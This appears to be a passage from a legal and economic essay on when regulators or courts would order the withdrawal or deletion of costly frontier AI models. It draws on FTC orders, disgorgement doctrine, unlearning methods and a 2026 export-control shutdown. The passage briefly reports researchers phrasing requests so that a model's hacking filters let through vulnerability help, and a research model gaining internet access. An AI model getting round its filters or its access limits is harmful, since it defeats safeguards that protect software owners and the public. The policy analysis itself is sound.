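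Frontier developers often train one large base model and then make several products by training it a little further. Those products all contain weights from the base model, so under the FTC's usual "in whole or in part" wording, an order against the base model could plausibly cover them all. The wording would also cover a successor trained from scratch on the same unlawful data.

Other connections are looser. Developers can train a new model on an old one's outputs, which is called distillation, and rivals do this too. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. An order against Claude that covered every model trained on its outputs could affect a company in another country that was not a party to the case. Developers also use their models to build the next ones, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of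 AI development inside frontier labs* describes. A successor may use none of the old model's weights or outputs but still be trained with code that the old model wrote. It would be hard to count such a model as derived from the old one without extending the order to nearly everything the company makes.

A regulator can keep L low by limiting the order to models that share the faulty weights, or by giving the developer time to rebuild the successor before removing it. But the developer chooses how its models are related long before any order. Building every product on a single base leaves the developer and its customers without a substitute if that base is withdrawn, which may protect the developer from an order far better than an expensive training run would. A second base model trained separately on licensed data would be a sensible precaution for customers, but it would also make an order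 against the first model easier to issue.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

Two developers interrupted their own work in late 2026, which gives some indication of what a delay costs. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

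Anthropic's computing bill gives a rough ceiling on the cost of its delay. The company was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter. If research still took about 60% of that, as Epoch's figures imply for 2025, six weeks of research computing would cost about $2.8 billion. The real cost was probably much lower, because smaller-scale research continued and Anthropic could use spare chips to serve customers. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is disappointing for safety, but it also suggests a developer can lose six weeks of its main training schedule without falling far behind.

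Both companies chose when to stop and held back models still in development, so customers kept the ones they already had. A regulator that withdraws a model in use also imposes a loss on its customers. The pauses are therefore better evidence about the loss from waiting for a replacement than about the whole of L. They still make it hard for a developer to argue that a suspension of a few weeks would ruin it.

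### The value of carrying out a threat

The comparison of L with H treats each case as if it were the regulator's last. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied what changes when a government faces the same temptation repeatedly. Their government promises low inflation but can give the economy a brief lift by creating more inflation than people expect. In each period it bears a cost of

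(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how harmful inflation is and b measures the benefit of a surprise. A government that nobody trusts ends up with inflation of b/a, and gains nothing from it because people see it coming.

Now suppose people believe the promise for as long as the government keeps it, and stop believing it for one period after a breach. Breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain of b²/2a today. The loss of trust brings an equal loss in the next period, but the government values that future loss at only a fraction q of its size. Since q is below one, the gain is always larger than the discounted loss, so the promise of zero inflation is not credible. The lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), which approaches zero as q approaches one, meaning that the government cares almost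 as much about the next period as about this one.

An AI regulator is in a similar position. In the earlier example, withdrawing the widely used model left society $5 billion worse off. But suppose the withdrawal persuades later developers to obey the rule when they would otherwise have broken it. Each spends $500 million on compliance and prevents $3 billion of harm, a net gain of $2.5 billion. Two such developers offset the loss if the regulator counts future gains in full. If the withdrawal has only an even chance of persuading each developer, it takes four for the expected gains to offset the loss.

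Short model lives strengthen the regulator's incentive to enforce an order. Each developer makes new decisions about data and testing every few months, so the regulator soon benefits from a reputation for enforcement and can spread the cost of earning it over many later cases. In Barro and Gordon's terms, the next period comes quickly, so the discount factor q is high. The United States also has so few frontier developers that each is likely to notice what happens to the others.

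Reputation is less reliable when the officials who bear the burden of an order will have left before the benefits arrive. A judge in a single copyright case may feel no duty to make the next case easier. If everyone knows which case will be the last, the regulator has no reputation to protect in it, and developers can reason backwards to doubt the earlier threats too. Barro and Gordon avoid this problem by assuming that the game has no known end, which seems reasonable for a permanent agency but less so for an administration in its final year.

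Developers also have to understand the reason for an order. When a regulator removes a model for breaking a published rule, developers learn to obey that rule. They could learn much less from the June 2026 order, because the government had not published its legal grounds. A regulator also proves little by deleting a small company's model that few people use, because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Developers can reasonably doubt that it would do the same to a model with millions of users.

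### Computing contracts and investors' losses

Sunk costs are harder to dismiss when the developer has also promised to keep spending. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. Rubio-Licht reports a wider total of $895 billion from the amended filing of 2 November, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on customer usage and is not backed by long-term contracts. If a withdrawal cut that revenue, Anthropic would still owe payments on the contracts it cannot cancel, and suppliers and lenders could lose money if it failed to pay.

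Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes who would bear some of those losses. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy chips that Anthropic leases for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom also covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The holders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and get paid last. Lenders have put another $15.2 billion into data centres for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the risk.

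These arrangements weaken the claim that the public would have to bear the loss. The unprotected lenders receive 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch lists regulation among the uncertainties that would ordinarily lead lenders to want a higher return, so the unprotected lenders are already being paid something for the risk that a regulator might act. Broadcom and Google, both large companies, chose to take on part of that risk because they profit when more chips are sold.

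The equipment would still exist after Anthropic stopped using it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic describes the market for computing as "intensely competitive" and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may put their own needs first. Those companies supply Anthropic with computing while selling rival AI products. If customers moved to a rival, it would need more chips, and Anthropic's unused ones would be an obvious source. Lenders might lose money, but society would lose only the output of the chips while they stood idle or changed hands.

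A short suspension would probably not stop the payments. If Anthropic lost half its revenue for four months, it would be short by about $11 billion at the third quarter's rate, and Tully reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. A longer interruption would be more dangerous. Anthropic has commitments of $448 billion by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue ran at $68 billion a year. It has to keep growing to pay for computing it has already agreed to buy, and an order that drove customers away for good could leave it unable to pay.

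Investors would react well before that point. Tully reports that Anthropic's expected stock-market value is $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, so a 10% fall in its shares would erase $180 billion to $200 billion on paper, many times the largest loss in the table. Much of that would reflect profits moving to competitors, whose own shares might rise. A careful regulator would leave that part out of L, but an elected official would hear about the whole loss from shareholders. Whether the losses would spread to banks or pension funds depends on how the industry has borrowed, which cannot be inferred from training costs.

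## The case for narrower remedies than deletion

A judge who declines to order the deletion of a frontier model may simply be applying the law. Courts try to match the remedy to the wrong, and critics of deletion argue that erasing an enormous model over a small share of its training data is disproportionate. On this view, a developer can expect some leniency even from a conscientious court, not only from a timid one. But that leniency depends on what the developer did and knew, so high training costs do not guarantee it.

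### The profit from the wrong

Supporters of deletion often justify it as a form of disgorgement, which can exceed the victim's loss. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, gives the example of an embezzler who takes $100,000 from an employer and uses it to buy property that has risen in value to $150,000 by the time the theft is discovered. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, because otherwise the embezzler would keep a $50,000 profit from the theft.

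In disgorgement, however, the wrongdoer gives up only the net profit attributable to the wrong, a limit Wilf-Townsend considers central to the remedy. The claimant has to offer evidence for a reasonable approximation of that profit. If the embezzler had put the $100,000 into a business already worth $100 million, the employer could not claim the whole business.

A model trained on vast amounts of data is more like the business than the property. Wilf-Townsend calculates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the data. The plays may help the model write a sonnet, but it would translate documents and write software about as well without them. If training on Shakespeare were unlawful, the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would still cover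 the entire model.

Lee makes a similar objection by asking what the developer would have done without the unlawful data. Deletion leaves the developer with no model, as if it would have built none, when it would often have trained nearly the same model on the remaining data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth $10 billion and the lawful version would have been worth $9.9 billion, so the developer gained $100 million from the wrong. After deletion it could train the lawful version, but retraining and lost sales might cost it $3 billion, or thirty times the gain.

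This way of measuring the gain fails when many people have the same complaint. Leaving out any one author's books would hardly change the model, so each author who sued alone would seem to have contributed almost nothing, even though leaving out every author's books could ruin it. Wilf-Townsend recognises the problem and suggests that courts hear such claims together. The estimate would then depend heavily on how many people joined the case, although the developer's conduct would be the same however many did.

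### Wilf-Townsend's test

Under the test, the court first roughly estimates the model's value and how much of it comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the court considers how culpable the developer was, compares the hardship of deletion with the harm of leaving the model in place, and looks for a less burdensome order that would work well enough.

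A start-up might promise to keep its users' photos private, then train a face-recognition program on them and sell it to shops. If it used no other data, all of the program's value comes from the broken promise, and the court can order deletion at the first step. Wilf-Townsend thinks the models in the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica plausibly fell into this category.

The amount of data can be a misleading measure of its value, though. Lee discusses CoCounsel, a legal assistant made by further training GPT-4 on more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions are a tiny fraction of the total training data but probably account for most of the product's value to lawyers. If a company had obtained such questions unlawfully, a court could reasonably order the legal assistant deleted and leave the general model alone.

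The risk that an order will destroy a valuable model also depends on who brings the case. A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can agree not to enforce it if the developer pays, so a valuable model will probably survive. An agency can hardly accept money to let a company keep profiting from a violation, so Wilf-Townsend advises agencies to take extra care before destroying a model. Private bargaining is more troubling when the unlawful data contributed little to the model, because the owner of a single article could threaten a model worth billions and demand a payment far above any harm suffered.

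### The *New York Times*'s demand

The best-known request for destruction, in the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, is a harder case for the test. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers in the litigation were asserting claims over 10.8 million works by November 2026. The judge had yet to decide whether training on them was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If it was fair use, the training needs no remedy. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government has sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability.

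If the publishers win and their works average 1,000 words, those works would come to about 14 billion tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the reported training data for GPT-4. Edited journalism is probably worth more per word than the average web page, but it is very unlikely to account for most of the model's value. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, accordingly named this suit as one where deletion would probably be disproportionate. The 2025 article is more guarded and says deletion might be justified if OpenAI infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. Both positions can be right if the first is about the publishers' works alone and the second is about all copyright holders' works.

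OpenAI copied the articles deliberately, but the law was unsettled at the time. Wilf-Townsend treats good faith under legal uncertainty as a reason against deletion. That excuse would be weaker for any model OpenAI trained on the same articles after December 2023, when the *Times* lawsuit put it on notice.

The hardship an order caused would depend on which models it covered. Most users have moved on from the models OpenAI was selling in 2023, so deleting those would do the public little harm and probably achieve little. An order that also covered their successors could affect hundreds of millions of people.

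The court would also have less drastic options, such as letting OpenAI keep its models but making it pay heavily for the infringement. The Copyright Act normally sets statutory damages at $750 or more for each infringed work. If the court counted each of the 10.8 million works separately, damages would be at least $8.1 billion, many times the estimated cost of any training run up to mid-2026.

Some of the harm may come from how a product works rather than from the model's weights. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief arguing that the training was likely fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers likely was not. Deleting the model would be a poor remedy for the fetching, because its replacement could fetch the same pages. An order to stop the fetching or pay for it would address the problem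 directly.

### Deletion because of harmful use

The cases so far concern how a developer obtained its data. Lee distinguishes these from cases in which people seek deletion because a model causes harm in use, even if the developer trained it lawfully. The technical step is the same in both, but the justification in the second resembles the one for a product recall, which protects the public from a dangerous defect whether or not the maker was at fault.

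Lee accepts that deletion can suit a tool with one foreseeable use. Amazon built a program to screen job applicants and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers edited the program to ignore particular terms but could not rule out other forms of discrimination, and Amazon scrapped it.

Often, though, the people using the tool are at fault. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in areas where white people were not the largest group, and the FTC alleged that staff sometimes reacted more drastically than the system recommended. Lee notes that a perfectly accurate system would not have prevented either problem. Rite Aid also did not develop face-recognition models, so it lost almost nothing when ordered to delete models. Limits on how the company watched and confronted customers suited the wrongdoing better.

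Lee's other objection is strongest for frontier models. One language model may run both a biased recruitment tool and a harmless email summariser. Deleting the model because of the recruitment tool would also disable the summariser, whose owner has done nothing wrong. Product recalls are usually narrower. When Takata's airbags proved dangerous, the recall covered only the car models that investigators could link to the failures, and it grew as they linked more. By the same reasoning, a regulator should ban the recruitment tool and leave the language model in service.

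Banning products works only if the harm stays within identifiable ones. Bans will not contain a dangerous ability that is in the language model itself and that anyone with an account can use. Lee does allow for deletion where the offence is egregious or the potential harm great, according to Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review of both legal articles.

### Removing part of a model

A court's choice would be much easier if the developer could remove the unlawful data's influence and keep the rest of the model. *AI Model Disgorgement*, by Achille, Kearns and two colleagues, compares ways to attempt this. All four worked for Amazon's cloud business, which had a commercial interest in alternatives to deletion, but they are candid about the methods' limits.

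Retraining without the data is the surest way to remove its influence, but also the most expensive. A developer can reduce the cost by saving copies of the weights during training and restarting from the last copy made before the model saw the data. This saves the most if the developer trained on its riskiest data last. If the data was scattered throughout the training run, the developer would have to restart near the beginning.

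Selective forgetting, also called unlearning, adjusts the finished weights instead. The developer estimates how the data to be forgotten changed the weights, reverses that change, and often adds random noise to hide what the estimate missed. More noise hides more of the data's influence but makes the model less accurate. Mathematicians can prove a limit on how much influence remains in a simple model, but the developer of a large neural network has to infer from tests whether the method worked.

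Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, state what complete success would mean. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data set and F the part to forget. If U is the unlearning procedure, then

U(A(D), F) should have the same probability distribution as A(D without F).

Nobody should be able to tell the edited model from one that never saw the data. Passing a finite set of test questions does not establish this, because a model can output a refusal when prompted for an article even though its weights still contain enough information to reproduce it.

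A survey of research up to August 2026 found that unlearning can appear to succeed but fail when testers try to recover the removed material. Testers have recovered "forgotten" material by rephrasing prompts, training the model a little further, and even storing its weights at lower precision, a routine way of making a model cheaper to run. Unlearning can also cause new harm, because someone with copies of the model from before and after the edit may be able to compare them and work out what the developer removed. A court that ordered unlearning would therefore need someone to keep testing the model, including after each update.

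Compartmentalisation is more reliable but requires planning. The developer divides the data into separate groups, trains a smaller model on each and combines their answers. If one group turns out to be unlawful, the developer drops the model trained on it, and the remaining models were never trained on that data. In image-recognition tests that Achille, Kearns and colleagues report, this approach could cut the cost of removing data to as little as 0.3% of the cost of full retraining, though the combined model made more errors. If the unlawful data appears in every group, the developer has to retrain every model.

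*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Each data owner trains a separate module alongside a shared public model, and the operator can leave out any module when the system runs. A court could then order the removal of one owner's module with little harm to everyone else. But the design does not work for models already trained in the usual way.

With differential privacy, the developer adds noise throughout training so that no small piece of data can noticeably affect the result. This protects a single person's records well but gives a much weaker guarantee for a large collection, such as a newspaper's archive. As of 2024, nobody had shown that it worked for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

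For frontier models already in use, then, the reliable methods are expensive or had to be planned before training, and the cheaper ones are unreliable. Wilf-Townsend suggests instead filtering a model's output, or a compulsory licence under which the developer pays whenever the model produces something close enough to a protected work. The fee could be set above the owner's loss to give the developer a reason to prevent copying. Both options would let some copies through, and the court would have to decide how close is close enough. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a copyright violation.

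### How courts treat disruptive orders

Judges already consider the disruption an order would cause, even after finding that a defendant broke the law. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected a practice of granting injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won their cases, and required them to satisfy the same four-part test as other plaintiffs. Justice Kennedy, writing separately for four justices, added that money may be enough when the invention is a small component of a product and the patent owner wants an injunction mainly as leverage in negotiations. A few articles in a vast training set fit that description well. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three, noted that courts had historically granted injunctions in most successful patent cases, so the ruling did not make injunctions exceptional.

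Wilf-Townsend finds a closer parallel in disputes over buildings that encroach on a neighbour's land. Courts usually let such a building stand and make its owner pay when the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the boundary. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court similarly let a polluting factory stay open if it paid its neighbours.

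These encroachment cases give some protection to costly structures, and by analogy to costly models, because retraining a model is like rebuilding a structure. But the protection is weaker for a builder who knew about the boundary and kept building. Courts are also reluctant to excuse an encroachment unless removal would be grossly disproportionate, and they often order the owner to take the structure down.

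Reserving narrower remedies for developers that took care solves part of the commitment problem. A developer that knowingly trains on unlawful data cannot then count on a narrower remedy, whereas if courts favoured every expensive model, it could protect itself by breaking the law on a large enough scale. The solution is incomplete because customers that rely on the model, such as hospitals, would lose just as much if the developer was dishonest.

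Administrative law offers a way to reduce that loss. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a federal appeals court found that the commission had not properly justified how it divided fees among the companies it licensed, but left the fee rule in force while the commission reconsidered it. Judges following that decision ask how serious the legal defect is and how disruptive it would be to cancel the rule in the meantime.

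A court could borrow this approach by letting a developer keep an unlawful model in service until it had trained a lawful replacement. The analogy is loose, since a company profiting from a violation is in a different position from an agency correcting its reasoning. A developer that could keep selling its model would also have little reason to hurry, so the court would need to set a deadline and perhaps make the developer hand over some of its revenue until then.

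### Replies from the defenders of deletion

Some supporters consider the severity of deletion an advantage. Technology companies have paid large fines and gone on breaking the law, and a fine leaves a harmful model in use. Wilf-Townsend concedes much of this, and agrees that penalties should rise when many offenders escape detection. But the increase still has to be related to the harm. In the invented example, a $3 billion loss would be needed to offset a $100 million gain only if the developer had about a one-in-thirty chance of being caught. A frontier developer facing several lawsuits over its data probably has a higher chance of being caught.

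Kaminski raises a more practical objection in Jotwell, warning that Wilf-Townsend's test could undo some of the central benefits of deletion. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation or work out how much the data contributed, and the test requires the second calculation. A wealthy developer could pay experts to dispute the estimate for years while the model stayed on sale.

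Wilf-Townsend argues that a rough estimate of the unlawful data's contribution will often be enough. One novel clearly contributes little to GPT-4, while private photos contribute a great deal to a face-recognition program trained on nothing else. Many disputes will fall between these extremes, such as one over a coding model that took a tenth of its data from unlawful sources. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss training-data attribution, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour back to particular data, but courts would have to decide how far to trust it. Courts could also presume that the unlawful data was valuable unless the developer proved otherwise. That seems fair when the developer holds the training records, and it would remove much of the benefit of delay.

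Kaminski also notes that the FTC ordered deletion more often after it lost an important power to recover money in 2021, and suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement for that power. Proportionality is a much stronger reason to refuse deletion when a court can impose a substantial penalty instead, as in copyright cases, where it can award billions in damages. In a privacy case where the FTC cannot obtain a comparable sum, refusing deletion could leave the developer with most of what it gained.

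### Dangerous models

Comparing a model's value with the contribution of unlawful data does not help decide whether to remove a model that helps people build weapons, because its developer may have trained it entirely on lawful data. The court or regulator has to compare the harm the model could still do with the loss from removing it. Wilf-Townsend agrees that serious continuing harm can justify deletion even when the developer was innocent and retraining would be very expensive.

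Imperfect remedies are also harder to accept when a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A filter that fails once in a million requests would protect a newspaper's copyright very well, but if people made ten million attempts to get help with such a weapon, it would let about ten through.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move a language model's hazardous knowledge into separate modules. The developer can then keep the full model for authorised users and release a version without those modules that has almost the same general ability. After some further clean-up, the method removed about as much of the hazardous knowledge as the strongest unlearning techniques. The evidence comes largely from a standard set of questions about hazardous subjects, and Xu and colleagues caution that this measures a model's answers rather than its capacity for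 harmful action.

Until such methods are dependable, the narrower remedy for a dangerous model is usually to withdraw it and keep the weights secure. Withdrawal is reversible and stops public access as completely as deletion would. Deletion adds protection mainly against theft of the weights or their misuse inside the company. A regulator would need evidence that one of those risks was serious before ordering deletion.

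## Orders made against AI models so far

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market because it considered the model dangerous, but it did not require the weights to be deleted. This case is the best available test of whether officials will act against a very expensive model. The deletion orders made since 2019 concern much smaller models, and the main copyright cases against AI developers that have concluded were settled.

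### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws in software. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has filters meant to block requests for help with hacking.

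On the Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason for the order. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it.

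The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Officials may not have expected this, but they kept the order in force afterwards, so they were willing to accept a complete shutdown for a while.

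The dispute began with Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers found a way to phrase requests that got Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated a flaw. Just Security cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

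Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its own tests, all eight of the other models it tried, including several of its older ones, could produce the same demonstration. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of outside security executives signed a letter supporting the company, which called the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the letter.

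Anthropic also objected to the procedure, saying in its statement that night that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts.

Administration officials blamed Anthropic, saying it had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, the government turned to compulsion only after persuasion failed.

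The legal basis remains uncertain. Early commentary pointed to the Commerce Department's power over exports that may help develop weapons of mass destruction, but Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. In an 18 June letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, four members of Congress, two from each party, identified a likely provision. This provision permits another kind of "is-informed" letter, for cases with an unacceptable risk of "military intelligence end use".

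The four asked what evidence there was of such a risk, and whether the department had skipped the public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law, because these laws govern transfers of technology and Lutnick applied them to the mere use of a model. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the order's legality to be settled in a later case.

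### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the restrictions if circumstances changed. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day.

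In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its current and future models, according to a statement by Lutnick quoted in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026). Anthropic added that it would give government testers early access to its most capable new models and provide computing capacity for their research. It had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

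The new filter probably did little for public safety. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's testers thought both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The promises about future models are likely to matter more. Rinehart thinks the government is moving towards "an ad hoc licensing regime", and a post by Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, supports that reading. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump's June executive order had not authorised mandatory approval.

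A suspension can be worth ordering even when permanent removal would not be. Suppose, with invented figures, that society loses $50 million for each day a model is off, and that the developer could make changes worth $2 billion to the public. Permanent removal might cost society many times $2 billion, but if the developer agrees to the changes after 18 days, the suspension has cost $900 million. The developer will often give in before the regulator does, because it also loses revenue to its competitors.

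This works only if the regulator knows what it wants. Four days into the shutdown, Stamos told Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that Anthropic had "no idea" how to satisfy the administration, because nobody had written down a standard. He contrasted this with the grounding of a Boeing aircraft, where the manufacturer knows why the plane was grounded and what repair will get it flying again.

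In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to suspend its processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority published a list of the specific changes it wanted, and the service returned after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and added an age check.

### Customers and allies

Stamos thought customers had escaped most of the damage because Fable 5 was so new. He said that if the government had pulled Opus 4.8, the older Anthropic model that many businesses were using, company systems would have failed all over the world, because most firms could not automatically switch to another supplier's model. Even firms with a backup had often not tested their instructions on it, so they could not predict how it would behave.

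Stamos was campaigning against the order and worked for an AI security start-up, so he had reasons to stress the danger. But if he was right, removing the older, less capable model would have done far more harm.

Some customers responded by reducing their dependence. Stamos cited Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, who expected companies to keep at least a backup model with downloadable weights. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every indirect way their software might call a frontier model, and to record when they lost access and which substitute they used.

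Foreign governments could not prepare as easily. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the order "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China.

The organisations on Lutnick's list of 26 June, which regained access first, were American, and Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners when the controls ended. This suggests that the US government gave the most weight to American losses. Restoring access in stages was also a practical way to make a suspension less harmful, because organisations defending important computer systems got the model back before the general public.

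### What investors learned

The order came after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A forecast published by FutureSearch put the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 at about 88% before the order and 78% after it. The reasoning was that regulators would take longer to review a prospectus that had to disclose such an unusual risk.

Anthropic disclosed the June order in its prospectus and warned that similar actions could occur again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its views on AI safety could attract "disproportionate regulatory action".

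Warnings like these are weak evidence of what a company expects, because lawyers include almost any risk that might later lead to a lawsuit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The company's valuation is more informative. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and by late October the expected valuation had roughly doubled. Rapid revenue growth probably explains most of the rise, and the shares might have been worth more without the order. But investors evidently did not think officials would repeatedly turn off Anthropic's best models for long periods.

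That conclusion may have been reasonable, given that the order lasted 18 days. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Roytburg during the shutdown that he expected a quick reconciliation followed by another dispute within weeks. He also thought the order might make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. A developer can worry about a sudden suspension and still doubt that the government would remove a model permanently.

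### How far the June case can be generalised

The June order shows that a high training cost does not guarantee a model's protection from withdrawal. Lutnick acted against a leading model from Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable private companies, despite the money the company had spent and its plans to sell shares. The model was offline within hours of his letter.

But the government's decision was also easy in several ways. Fable 5 was three days old, customers could go back to Opus 4.8, and officials could reverse a mistake because the weights survived. None of this would be true of an order to delete a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

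In February 2026, before the June order, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use. Two days after the June shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had already expelled the company "forever". In August a federal district court ruled that the government's actions in the Pentagon dispute were retaliatory and violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Those rulings do not concern the June order, but they make it harder to assume that officials were thinking only about security.

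Stamos offered a charitable explanation, that officials overreacted to a technical finding they did not fully understand, and an uncharitable one, that they wanted an excuse to punish a company that had defied them. The second would explain why they left alone other models that could do the same things. The first fits better with how the dispute ended, since the terms Lutnick published were about security. Axios reported that the government had also put one of OpenAI's models through reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure.

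Anthropic's own publicity may also have contributed. Stamos said the company had invited trouble by presenting Mythos as far more capable than every other model. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Officials who took Anthropic's warnings seriously would naturally have worried when they heard someone had got past its filters.

If the order was partly a punishment, it is poor evidence about how a neutral regulator would weigh the public's losses. It would still weaken the case that a model's value protects it, because an official who wants to hurt a company gains more by suspending its best product than a minor one. Other developers would conclude that they should stay on good terms with the government, not that they should take more care with dangerous abilities.

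### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC has a longer record, and its orders go further by requiring companies to erase models. The table lists the best-known cases and the deletion by the face-recognition company Clarifai, which some accounts count among them.

| Company | Year | Models deleted or covered by the order | Size or condition at the time |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Models built from Facebook users' data | Bankrupt since 2018 |
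| Everalbum | 2021 | Face-recognition models built from users' photos and videos | Start-up that had closed its photo app |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Models built from data about children who used its weight-loss app | Annual revenue of about $1.2 billion |
| Edmodo | 2023 | Models built from schoolchildren's data | Had closed its US service and could not pay its $6 million penalty |
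| Ring | 2023 | Models built from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully | Owned by Amazon |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Face-recognition models built from images of shoppers | Large pharmacy chain in bankruptcy |
| Clarifai | 2026 | Face-recognition models built from dating-site photos; no FTC order | Private company with military contracts |

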